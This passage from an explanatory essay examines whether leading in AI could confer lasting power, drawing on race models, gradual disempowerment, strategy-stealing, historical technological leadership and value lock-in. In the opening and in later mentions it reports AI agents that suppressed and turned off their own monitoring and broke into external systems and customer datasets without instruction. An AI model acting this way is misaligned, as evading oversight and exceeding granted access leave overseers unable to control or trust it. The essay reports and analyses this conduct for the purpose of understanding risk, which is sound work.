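The July incident is evidence that the people who run an AI company do not fully control its AI, although so far it has been safe to assume that they do. Boone adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the report covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

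Outsiders have also begun to examine this kind of risk. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A low risk rating is reassuring for now, but it can mean either that a developer has its models under control or only that they aren't yet capable of catastrophic harm.

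The difference matters for the claim that the front-runner will decide the future, since a model that is safe only because it can't do much gives its owner little power. If limited capability is the main reason for the low rating, Anthropic has not yet shown that it could control a model capable enough to give the company a decisive strategic advantage.

An AI that its developer doesn't fully control doesn't necessarily have much power. The agents in July seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets in about two and a half days, but afterwards OpenAI still owned the computers they ran on. To hold power for long, AI systems would need a secure supply of chips and electricity, or people willing to keep supplying them.

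### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence without anyone seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and do the work. If AI did most of this, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if no laws changed.

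The US federal government gets more than 80% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of it on wages, so it has a financial interest in a population that is healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, its financial interest would be in keeping those companies happy. The companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying for laws that suited them, and AI systems would write much of the news about those laws, with each change making the next one easier.

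The owners might not stay in control either. The paper cites a similar account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate their internal decisions to work faster and then prefer to deal with other companies that have done the same. An owner who insisted on understanding every contract before signing would lose business to one who let the AI sign. She might still own all the shares, but dismissing the AI would mean giving up most of what made the company valuable.

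*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this argument and a similar one, points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a real weakness, because AI development needs enormous investment, new power stations and a fairly calm country. People who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time, and could use them to tax AI companies or stop new data centres. This reply is most convincing if the losses are fast and painful, and less so if people receive generous payments and cheaper goods while their influence declines, because few would then have an obvious reason to protest.

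Retired people show that a group can keep a great deal of influence without working. Social Security and Medicare, which mostly serve older Americans, take up about a third of the federal budget, and politicians who try to cut them tend to face a backlash. But pensioners have allies among younger people, who, unlike AI systems, expect to grow old and need a pension themselves. Pensioners also live in a country whose officials still respect election results.

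States that live on oil are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Saudi Arabia has never had a national election for its rulers. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries' histories in a 2011 study and found that growing oil income didn't generally make a country less democratic. This is encouraging, but even the richest oil states still need workers, soldiers and police. No government has yet managed without both its people's taxes and their labour.

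## How competition limits what the winners can aim for

Even someone with full control of the leading company or country has to keep it ahead of its rivals, and this can force them to sacrifice what they wanted the lead for. They might give up safety to win a race and then cause a disaster. Over a much longer time, groups that put everything into growth might crowd out groups that spend some of their resources on what they value.

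### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, $x$, is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $x - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

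A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ measures the teams' enmity. At 0, they don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A second number, $\mu$, measures how much the teams' skill can differ. Skill mostly decides the race if $\mu$ is large, but if it is small, the teams are about equally good and can win only by cutting corners on safety.

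In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety. The easiest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so they all choose the same $s$. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by $\varepsilon$, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

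$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time, and half of those wins end in disaster, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, but with an expected payoff of 0.5. Because both teams cut safety equally, neither gains an advantage in the race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

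Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
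| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take most of the risks and are less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

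In this model, knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to work out when cutting corners would be to its advantage. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. A leader that is far ahead can take every precaution and still win, but the closer the second team gets, the fewer precautions the leader can take, until it can take almost none.

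These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the value of $\mu$ or $e$ for real AI companies. The model also leaves out customers and governments. Parents pay extra for safe car seats, and a company whose AI kept leaking hospital records would lose business, so competition can make products safer. This works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, and much less well for a small chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody. A newer model by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives some support to the finding about the number of teams. According to the University of Chicago, they found that each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies enter the race.

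Enmity in the model depends on what the teams believe. A team has little reason to risk a disaster if it expects to do well in second place, but a strong reason if it thinks the winner will rule the world. So if the racers believe that the best technology gives its owner power over the future, the race becomes more dangerous, even if that belief is false.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

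The model assumes that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two countries and change this assumption. If the two countries' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. They call $m$ the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 2, 73% if it is 10, and over 99% if it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which $m$ is infinite.

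More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because each cut to safety raises the chance of winning by more. When two countries learn each other's capabilities, they may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. The danger from close rivals matters more in very decisive races, so public information is worse than private information there, at least between bitter enemies. In less decisive races, public information is safer. For one pair of settings with high enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at an $m$ of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

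Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. In the satellite race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The American programme was slow and often delayed until October 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed how close the two countries were. The United States launched its first satellite four months later.

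These cases fit the model only loosely, because building a thousand missiles isn't the same as skimping on precautions while inventing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that physicists published freely on nuclear fission while the bomb seemed distant and became secretive once it seemed achievable. That fits the idea that decisive races are riskier, but the Second World War began in the same period and would have made them secretive anyway.

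The leading AI companies of 2026 are close rivals, and anyone can compare their released models. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the danger depends on how decisive the companies think the race is. People will see it as very decisive if they expect the first company that automates AI research to stay ahead permanently, but not if they expect the others to catch up within months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This describes AI better than the original set-up does, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had won the race. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each is slowed by all of its own precautions but controls only part of the total risk. With maximum enmity, no information and an equal split of the risk, each side takes half the precautions it would take in the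 original set-up.

In a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) considers how much risk sensible leaders would accept in a race by comparing it to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. In a standard version with two bidders, each pays on average a third of what the prize is worth. Suppose a president thinks that winning would be as good, compared with the present, as nuclear war would be bad. By this reasoning, the president would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe finds it somewhat reassuring that rational racers stop well short of certain disaster. But he expects real leaders to do worse, because they may care about winning for its own sake and will tend to think their own project safer than everyone else's.

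### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

Racers can do better if they agree on precautions and keep the agreement. In the example with two teams, a pact to take every precaution would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.82 would win 67% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.54, while the honest team's would fall to 0.33. The cheating team gains very little, so even a small penalty would make cheating a mistake. The honest team loses a third of its payoff, so it will want to check what the other is doing.

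In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

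Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, urging the whole industry to slow down and work more on safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption.

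Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to compete less, which would give subscribers worse AI for their money. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts can infer an agreement even if nobody signed one. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

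If AI companies agreed to slow down together, an appeal to safety might not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing before the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this justification. An AI company can still slow down by itself, but competition discourages this. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from joint safety work even when it would clearly help. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, discusses legal "safe harbors" that would protect such work.

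Antitrust law probably isn't the main obstacle, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new top models by late November, so the September statements had no obvious effect on releases, although the companies may already have trained those models by then. The releases make it harder for the plaintiffs to show, as they must, that an agreement existed and harmed someone. Another article in Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did so "in a verifiable manner". The company would therefore need a way to check what its competitors were doing.

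OpenAI paused alone when it stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. A company can survive an eleven-day pause when its foreign rivals are months behind, but a year-long pause would be much harder to survive, as the executive in the opening example found.

Dafoe argues that for an agreement to last, the parties have to agree on which actions are too risky, see whether others comply, and have some way to enforce compliance. Checking compliance is particularly hard, since an inspector who can examine a rival's training run may also learn how to copy it. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal that might be self-enforcing, in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this. Such a deal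 would be harder with AI because the dangerous and the useful discoveries are often the same.

Twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, faced a similar problem in 1863. They asked the British government to restrict child labour because they didn't believe manufacturers could do it by agreement. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the next year, which solved the problem because the laws bound every pottery in the country. An American law could likewise bind American AI companies, but it would slow Chinese ones only to the extent that they depend on American chips and models.

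### How slow growth could squeeze out values

Even if the race ends without a disaster and several groups survive, Bostrom argued in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, that they could still lose what they care about through many generations of competition. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that spent time on music, friendship or jokes would make fewer copies than minds that only worked. In another scenario, minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left, though the economy could keep growing throughout.

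Bostrom argues that evolution may not preserve activities such as dancing, even though it produced them. He suggests that many of them may have survived because they were hard to fake. A good dancer, for example, is probably healthy. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, such as by letting others inspect them, dancing would lose this advantage.

The selection can be slow. Imagine two groups of equal size. One invests its whole surplus and grows at 3% a year. The other spends a tenth of its surplus on art, care for the old or anything else that adds nothing to growth, so it grows at 2.7%. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of their sizes after $t$ years is

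$$e^{(0.03 - 0.027)t}$$

After 100 years, the first group is 1.35 times as large as the second. After 1,000 years, it is about 20 times as large and has 95% of the total. If the two groups instead grew at 30% and 27%, they would reach the same ratio in 100 years.

The faster group has to double about 43 times to reach 20 to 1, however long each doubling takes. If growth after AGI became so fast that each doubling took a month, this would take less than four years. But 43 doublings would make the group about nine trillion times as large as it started. If its energy use grew in proportion from the 20 terawatts or so that people use today, it would need about half of the sun's total output. The sun's output therefore limits how far this kind of selection can go before growth has to slow down, unless the groups spread to other stars.

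Values also survive much better when they use less of a group's surplus. A group that spent 1% of its surplus on them instead of 10% would still have 43% of the total after the same 43 doublings. Even the slower group in the example keeps getting richer. It becomes enormously rich and would have little to complain about if its property were safe. Its falling share becomes a serious problem if the larger group can take the smaller group's property or claim all the unowned resources first.

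Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses the term "value erosion" for a broader version of this idea. Racers cut safety because precautions slow them down, and competitors may also give up anything else that hurts their performance, such as privacy or equality. His later chapter gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared notes for a hearing in Congress saying that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies", in case anyone proposed it. This is a good example of how people use competition to argue against other values, but weaker evidence that the pressure is real, because Zuckerberg had a reason to say it whether or not it was true.

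The usual objection is that people have become richer and freer during centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that earlier changes benefited people less. The first farmers, for example, often had worse health than the hunter-gatherers around them, but farming spread because it fed more people per square kilometre. He thinks the last two centuries went better because industrial countries needed educated, willing workers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that AI could end that need.

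### Copying the winning strategy and spending later

The main reply to the argument from selection is that a group can delay spending on what it values. A group that wants art could invest everything, grow at 3% like its rival, and start spending on art when the competition is over. Christiano (2019) develops this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* for a contest between people and AI systems with different aims.

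He supposes that such systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, then each group could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep 99% of the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy the AI in this way and that doing so gains them "flexible" influence, which they can put to any use later. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

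Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. People may be unable to make AI follow their aims, so that the best AI is useful only to someone who wants whatever it happens to pursue.
2. Later generations may want different things from the people who saved for them.
3. Companies and bureaucracies can drift towards aims that no person holds, and some aims may make them more effective than others.
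4. People are fragile. An AI that can do without them could threaten to release a plague.
5. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can manipulate the owner.
6. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, even if they aren't better.
7. A small group can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by copying the threat.
8. Groups that don't mind destroying the world can use methods that careful groups can't.
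9. Groups with simple, explicit aims may find it easier to combine.
10. Many civilisations like ours may exist only in simulations, and this could change which strategies are best in ways that are hard to predict.
11. People also care about the present. If they put only a tenth of their resources into long-run influence and the AI puts in everything, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%.

Christiano considers the first of these assumptions the most important. He admits that it isn't strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to be a sensible starting point. He also notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because the majority can stop it.

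The reply works well against slow selection of the kind in the growth example. A group that copies its rival loses time but keeps its share. At 3% growth, 43 doublings would take a thousand years, during which the group would have to do without art, and its descendants might well forget why they were waiting. With monthly doublings, the wait would be less than four years. Faster growth therefore makes selection more urgent but also much easier to wait out.

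Copying a rival's strategy works less well in a race. Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because he thinks someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to do so than someone who is only being reckless. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the danger comes from accidents, and a careful team that copies a reckless one makes an accident more likely. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* gives an example in which copying doesn't help. Two players, A and B, take turns with a button. Whoever presses it has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. A player can also pass or surrender, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both value their own win at 3 and destruction at 0, but A values a win for B at 2, while B values a win for A at 0.

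A moves first. If A presses, it expects 1.8. If A passes, B will press, because 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3, and A can then expect only 1.2. A surrenders because that gives it 2 for certain. Both players have the same moves, but B gets everything because A finds losing acceptable. In the terms of the race models, the less hostile side gives way. A's choice is reasonable, since it also avoids the disaster. But over many such contests, the players least willing to share the future would end up controlling it.

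In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai raised a different problem: people make mistakes. An AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the foolish ones, while an AI with its own aims doesn't have this problem. Christiano replied that an owner could tell the AI to gather resources and keep the owner in control of them. But he worried that people might hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Such mistakes matter because a group can copy a strategy only if its members recognise it and stick to it.

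### Ending the selection

If growing fastest brought no advantage, groups wouldn't have to copy anyone. Bostrom argues that a singleton, the single highest authority described earlier, could change which groups do well. In the growth example, it could tax a tenth of the first group's surplus and spend the money on something that adds nothing to growth, such as museums. Both groups would then grow at 2.7%, and their shares would stay equal while the tax lasted. A singleton could also prevent a rush to seize resources in space, where the fastest groups might otherwise use up much of what they reached.

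A world authority could limit competition through a tax without controlling much else. Governments already restrict competition within their borders when they limit working hours or ban child labour, and under such laws the owner of a Staffordshire pottery could still make whatever cups he liked. But the tax would have to cover every serious competitor. If one country were left out and invested everything, it would slowly outgrow the others, and they would come under pressure to drop the tax. A world authority strong enough to prevent this could become a tyranny, a danger Dafoe also warns about.

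The tax is easier to agree on early. Two groups of equal size might both accept it, since neither can be sure of staying ahead. Once the fast growers have 95% of the world's resources, the slow growers can no longer impose it, and the fast growers have little reason to agree to it.

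## Whether an early advantage can become permanent

The last step of the claim is that the advantage endures, and the historical evidence on this seems mixed. Rich and poor regions have often kept their relative positions for centuries, but the country at the top has changed repeatedly. A country can win a technological race, grow rich from it, conquer other countries and still lose its position within a century, as Portugal did. In 1498 its ships became the first to reach India from Europe by sea, and by 1581 the king of Spain was also the king of Portugal.

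### Whether old technology predicts modern wealth

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) estimated which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 within the borders of more than 100 modern countries. For the two earlier dates they looked for 12 basic technologies, such as writing, pottery, pack animals and iron weapons. For 1500 they looked for 24, including paper, the magnetic compass and muskets, and left out anything that Europeans later brought to their colonies.

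They scored each country from 0 to 1 in five sectors and took the average. Korea in 1000 BC, for example, scores 1 in both farming and industry. It scores 0.5 in transport, because people had pack animals but no carts, and 0.5 in weapons, because they had bronze but not yet iron. It scores 0 in communication, because nobody there could write, for an average of 0.6.

The scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 each have a correlation of 0.69 with the scores for 1500. The 1500 scores account for 18% of the variation between countries in income per head in 2002 (on a logarithmic scale). The two earlier sets of scores account for almost none of it by themselves.

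The biggest exceptions are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. People there used some of the world's simplest technology in 1500, but settlers, mostly from Europe, largely replaced them. Comin and colleagues therefore also gave each country the average score of the places where the ancestors of its present population lived in 1500. If 80% of a country's people have ancestors from a place that scored 0.9 and the rest have ancestors from a place that scored 0.1, the country gets 0.74.

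After this adjustment, the scores for the year 1500 account for 50% of the variation in income. The highest possible score is associated with 26 times the income of the lowest, or 6 to 13 times after allowing for climate and access to the sea. So the advantage stayed with peoples more than with places, and some peoples spread it by taking other people's land.

### What the correlation cannot show

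Comin and colleagues don't conclude that old technology caused modern wealth, since something else may have caused both. A well-governed region, for example, might have adopted new technology quickly in 1500 and again in 1900. But they do think that old technology makes new technology easier to adopt. A country that already had steam engines and iron rails could combine them into a railway. Leaving out random noise, their model is

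$$A_t - A_{t-1} = A_{t-1}^{\gamma}\,e^{\theta}$$

Here $A$ is a country's level of technology, $\theta$ stands for everything else that helps it adopt more, and $\gamma$ sets how much the existing level helps. Suppose one country has twice the technology of another and $\theta$ is the same for both. If $\gamma$ is 1, the leader gains twice as much in each period and keeps twice the technology of the follower. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the leader gains only 1.4 times as much, and the ratio between them gradually shrinks. If $\gamma$ is 2, the leader gains four times as much, and the ratio grows.

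To separate the two explanations, Comin and colleagues compared sectors within each country. Good government should help farming, transport and industry about equally, so it can't easily explain why a country that was unusually strong in one of them in 1500 is still strong in it today. They found that such strengths persist, but each point of advantage in 1500 goes with only about 0.3 of a point today. The comparison is rough, because the modern scores measure how heavily people use a technology, while the old ones measure only whether anyone used it. Still, a figure so far below one is more consistent with an advantage that fades than with a permanent one.

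The scores also say little about who was in front. These are the averages for four regions that were already advanced in ancient times:

| | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 | Late twentieth century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

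All four score close to the maximum in AD 0, partly because Comin and colleagues gave full marks to every area with a written history. In 1500 they were all well ahead of the Americas, which averaged 0.14. But Western Europe began behind China and the Middle East and later passed both. The study is therefore better evidence that a group of advanced regions can stay ahead of others than that the leading region can stay ahead of the rest of the group.

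### Cardwell's law

According to Donald Cardwell, a British historian of technology, countries stay highly inventive only for "an historically short period" (quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free*). Historians call this Cardwell's law. It is hard to test, since "historically short" could mean fifty years or three hundred. Some turnover would also happen by chance. If luck decided which of ten equally capable countries led in each generation, a leader would keep its place only one time in ten.

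The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2003) argues in *Thinking About Technology and Institutions* that, before about 1750, success itself brought progress to an end in three ways. Richer people had more surviving children, who then had to share the same farmland. Craftsmen improved an invention by trial and error but soon got stuck because nobody knew why it worked. Wealth also attracted tax collectors, pirates, invaders and monopolists.

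People whose skills or equipment would lose value also fought inventions. In 1561 a coppersmith in Nuremberg invented a better lathe, and the city council made him promise not to sell it to anyone outside his craft. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, points out that the losers from an invention are often a small group who know each other, while the customers who would gain are scattered. He thinks such resistance contributed to Britain's loss of technological leadership after 1850, though he doesn't claim it was the main cause.

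Most of these brakes are weaker now. Birth rates fall as countries get richer, and science helps engineers avoid dead ends. Mokyr argues that success now tends to lead to more success, which would make a modern lead last longer than a medieval one. The United States has been the richest large country for more than a century.

### How China lost its lead

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China was probably the most technologically advanced country in the world. Its printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, its sailors used the magnetic compass, and its armies used gunpowder. But the Jurchen, a people from the north-east, captured the capital in 1127 and took the northern half of the country. The Mongols conquered the rest by 1279, using Chinese engineers and gunpowder and, at one key siege, stone-throwing machines built by experts from the Middle East.

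The Song dynasty's defeat is strong evidence against the idea that the side with the best technology wins. The Song had better technology than their enemies in most fields, but they were short of horses, and their enemies could capture or hire the people who knew how to make Song weapons.

China remained inventive and rich after the conquest. From 1405 the Ming dynasty sent huge fleets, the first with about 27,000 men, across the Indian Ocean as far as East Africa. The court ended the voyages in 1433. They were expensive, and the Mongols, who captured the emperor in 1449, still threatened the north. The government also banned private overseas trade for much of the next century and beyond.

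Stopping the voyages may have been sensible, but nobody else in China was free to continue them. In Europe, Columbus could ask the rulers of Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr argues that competition between states kept European rulers from suppressing new ideas, because inventors and scholars could leave. Galileo's banned books, for example, came out in Protestant cities. Mokyr concedes that India and the Middle East were also divided for much of their history without similar results. He thinks Europe also benefited from a single community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders.

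When China fell behind depends on the measure. Western Europe was already slightly ahead in 1500 on the scores above, partly because it had adopted Chinese inventions. Hoffman dates the clear gap in weapons to the late seventeenth century. Mokyr sees no significant European advantage around 1769 in most things, including life expectancy and literacy, but an unmistakable one by 1914. China's fall from the lead wasn't permanent either, since it is now one of the two leading countries in AI.

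The Song lost partly because, for most of history, poor people with good horses could conquer rich ones. That changed in the nineteenth century, when industrial countries became the strongest as well as the richest. No country has lost an industrial lead to mounted invaders. If other causes of turnover in technological leadership disappeared too, Cardwell's law might stop holding.

### Why AI might end the turnover

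*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

A computer can store goals exactly. Founders today can leave only a text, and later judges argue about what it meant. With AGI, they could leave a system that understands what they meant and can answer new questions as they would have. Keeping copies in different places would protect the system from accidents, because the surviving copies could replace any that failed. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten in that year is one in $10^{20}$.

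Second, AI could enforce the goals. Soldiers and officials die, and the people who replace them may disagree with the founders. AI systems could do their jobs instead, and the original system could be restored from storage to check whether its successors still had the same goals. The philosopher William MacAskill compares consulting the original system to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.

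Third, the institution needs protection from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself. A single dominant power could do the same.

MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is replying to the objection that history has always been in flux, so nothing we do now is likely to matter in the distant future. A ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably, he points out, but it always comes to rest. The comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that history will slow down too. He gives seven, each of which would remove a familiar cause of change:

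| What has brought change | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or an end to ageing |
| New generations have different values | Designing the preferences of AI systems and children |
| People change their minds | Editing one's own beliefs to make them permanent |
| Soldiers and officials disobey | AI that enforces fixed rules |
| Inventions upset the existing order | Reaching the point where little is left to invent |
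| Countries and ideologies compete | One dominant power |
| Foreign armies invade | Weapons that make defence much easier than attack |

Mary I of England, for example, had Protestants burned at the stake to keep the country Catholic. She died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth made England Protestant again. If Mary had lived forever, or had been able to choose her successor's beliefs, her policy might have lasted.

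A ruler wouldn't need all seven on the first day. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a regime secures itself for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast the regime's risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods (about 10,000 years) and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, and it will eventually lose power. But if the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

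MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of what is now uncertain about how good the long-run future will be, and that most of this will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Supporters of this view disagree about how solid it is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mainly argues that lock-in is possible, not that anyone will get the chance to bring it about and take it.

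### What could still undo a lock-in

The people who set up such an institution would have to agree on its goals, and its permanence would make agreement harder. They could accept a poor compromise if they expected to revise the rules in ten years, but they would fight much harder over permanent rules. Suppose, for example, that people can copy their minds onto computers. Giving each copy a vote would let someone who makes a million copies outvote a city, but giving copies no vote might leave most of the people in existence without a say. MacAskill suggests that countries could build AI systems to enforce treaties between them once they can reliably inspect each other's AI, but enforcement would not help them reach an agreement in the first place.

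The founders could also make a mistake in specifying the goals. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 although nobody had asked them to, and a constitution would be much harder to specify than a test. Exact copying would preserve the mistake. Lock-in would still be possible, but the founders would have shaped the future without getting what they wanted. They could guard against this by allowing amendments, but then a later majority, or whoever gained control of the amendment process, could change the rest of the constitution too.

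Another weakness of identical copies is that one flaw can affect them all. The calculation with ten copies assumed that they fail independently. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of something that defeats every copy at once, such as a hack, the institution has an even chance of ending within about 7,000 years. That is longer than any government has lasted, but far short of a million years.

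A dictator who lives for centuries could get bored, lose faith in his ideology or decide to give up power. MacAskill accepts this but thinks a dictator is less likely than other people to reconsider, because nobody around him would dare to argue. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. But the copies might turn on each other, since Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot and each copy would know how dangerous the others were. A ruler could instead edit his own mind to make his loyalties permanent, but he would have to be very sure of them first.

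Rivals are probably the most serious near-term obstacle to making an early advantage permanent. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, because very fast growth would turn even a small lead into a decisive one. As earlier sections explained, this requires either industry that doubles within weeks or months or a leader that keeps its best AI to itself. If several powers survive instead, each might lock in its own system at home, but none could be sure of keeping it. A power that gave up useful inventions to preserve its rules would still face the same selection pressure as the others. The Ming court's restrictions on trade, for example, did not stop European ships from arriving in 1513.

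This problem would end if defence became much easier than attack, or if there were nothing important left to invent. Nobody knows whether or when either will happen. Until then, a regime would have to survive while technology changed faster than ever.

### Locking in rulers and locking in values

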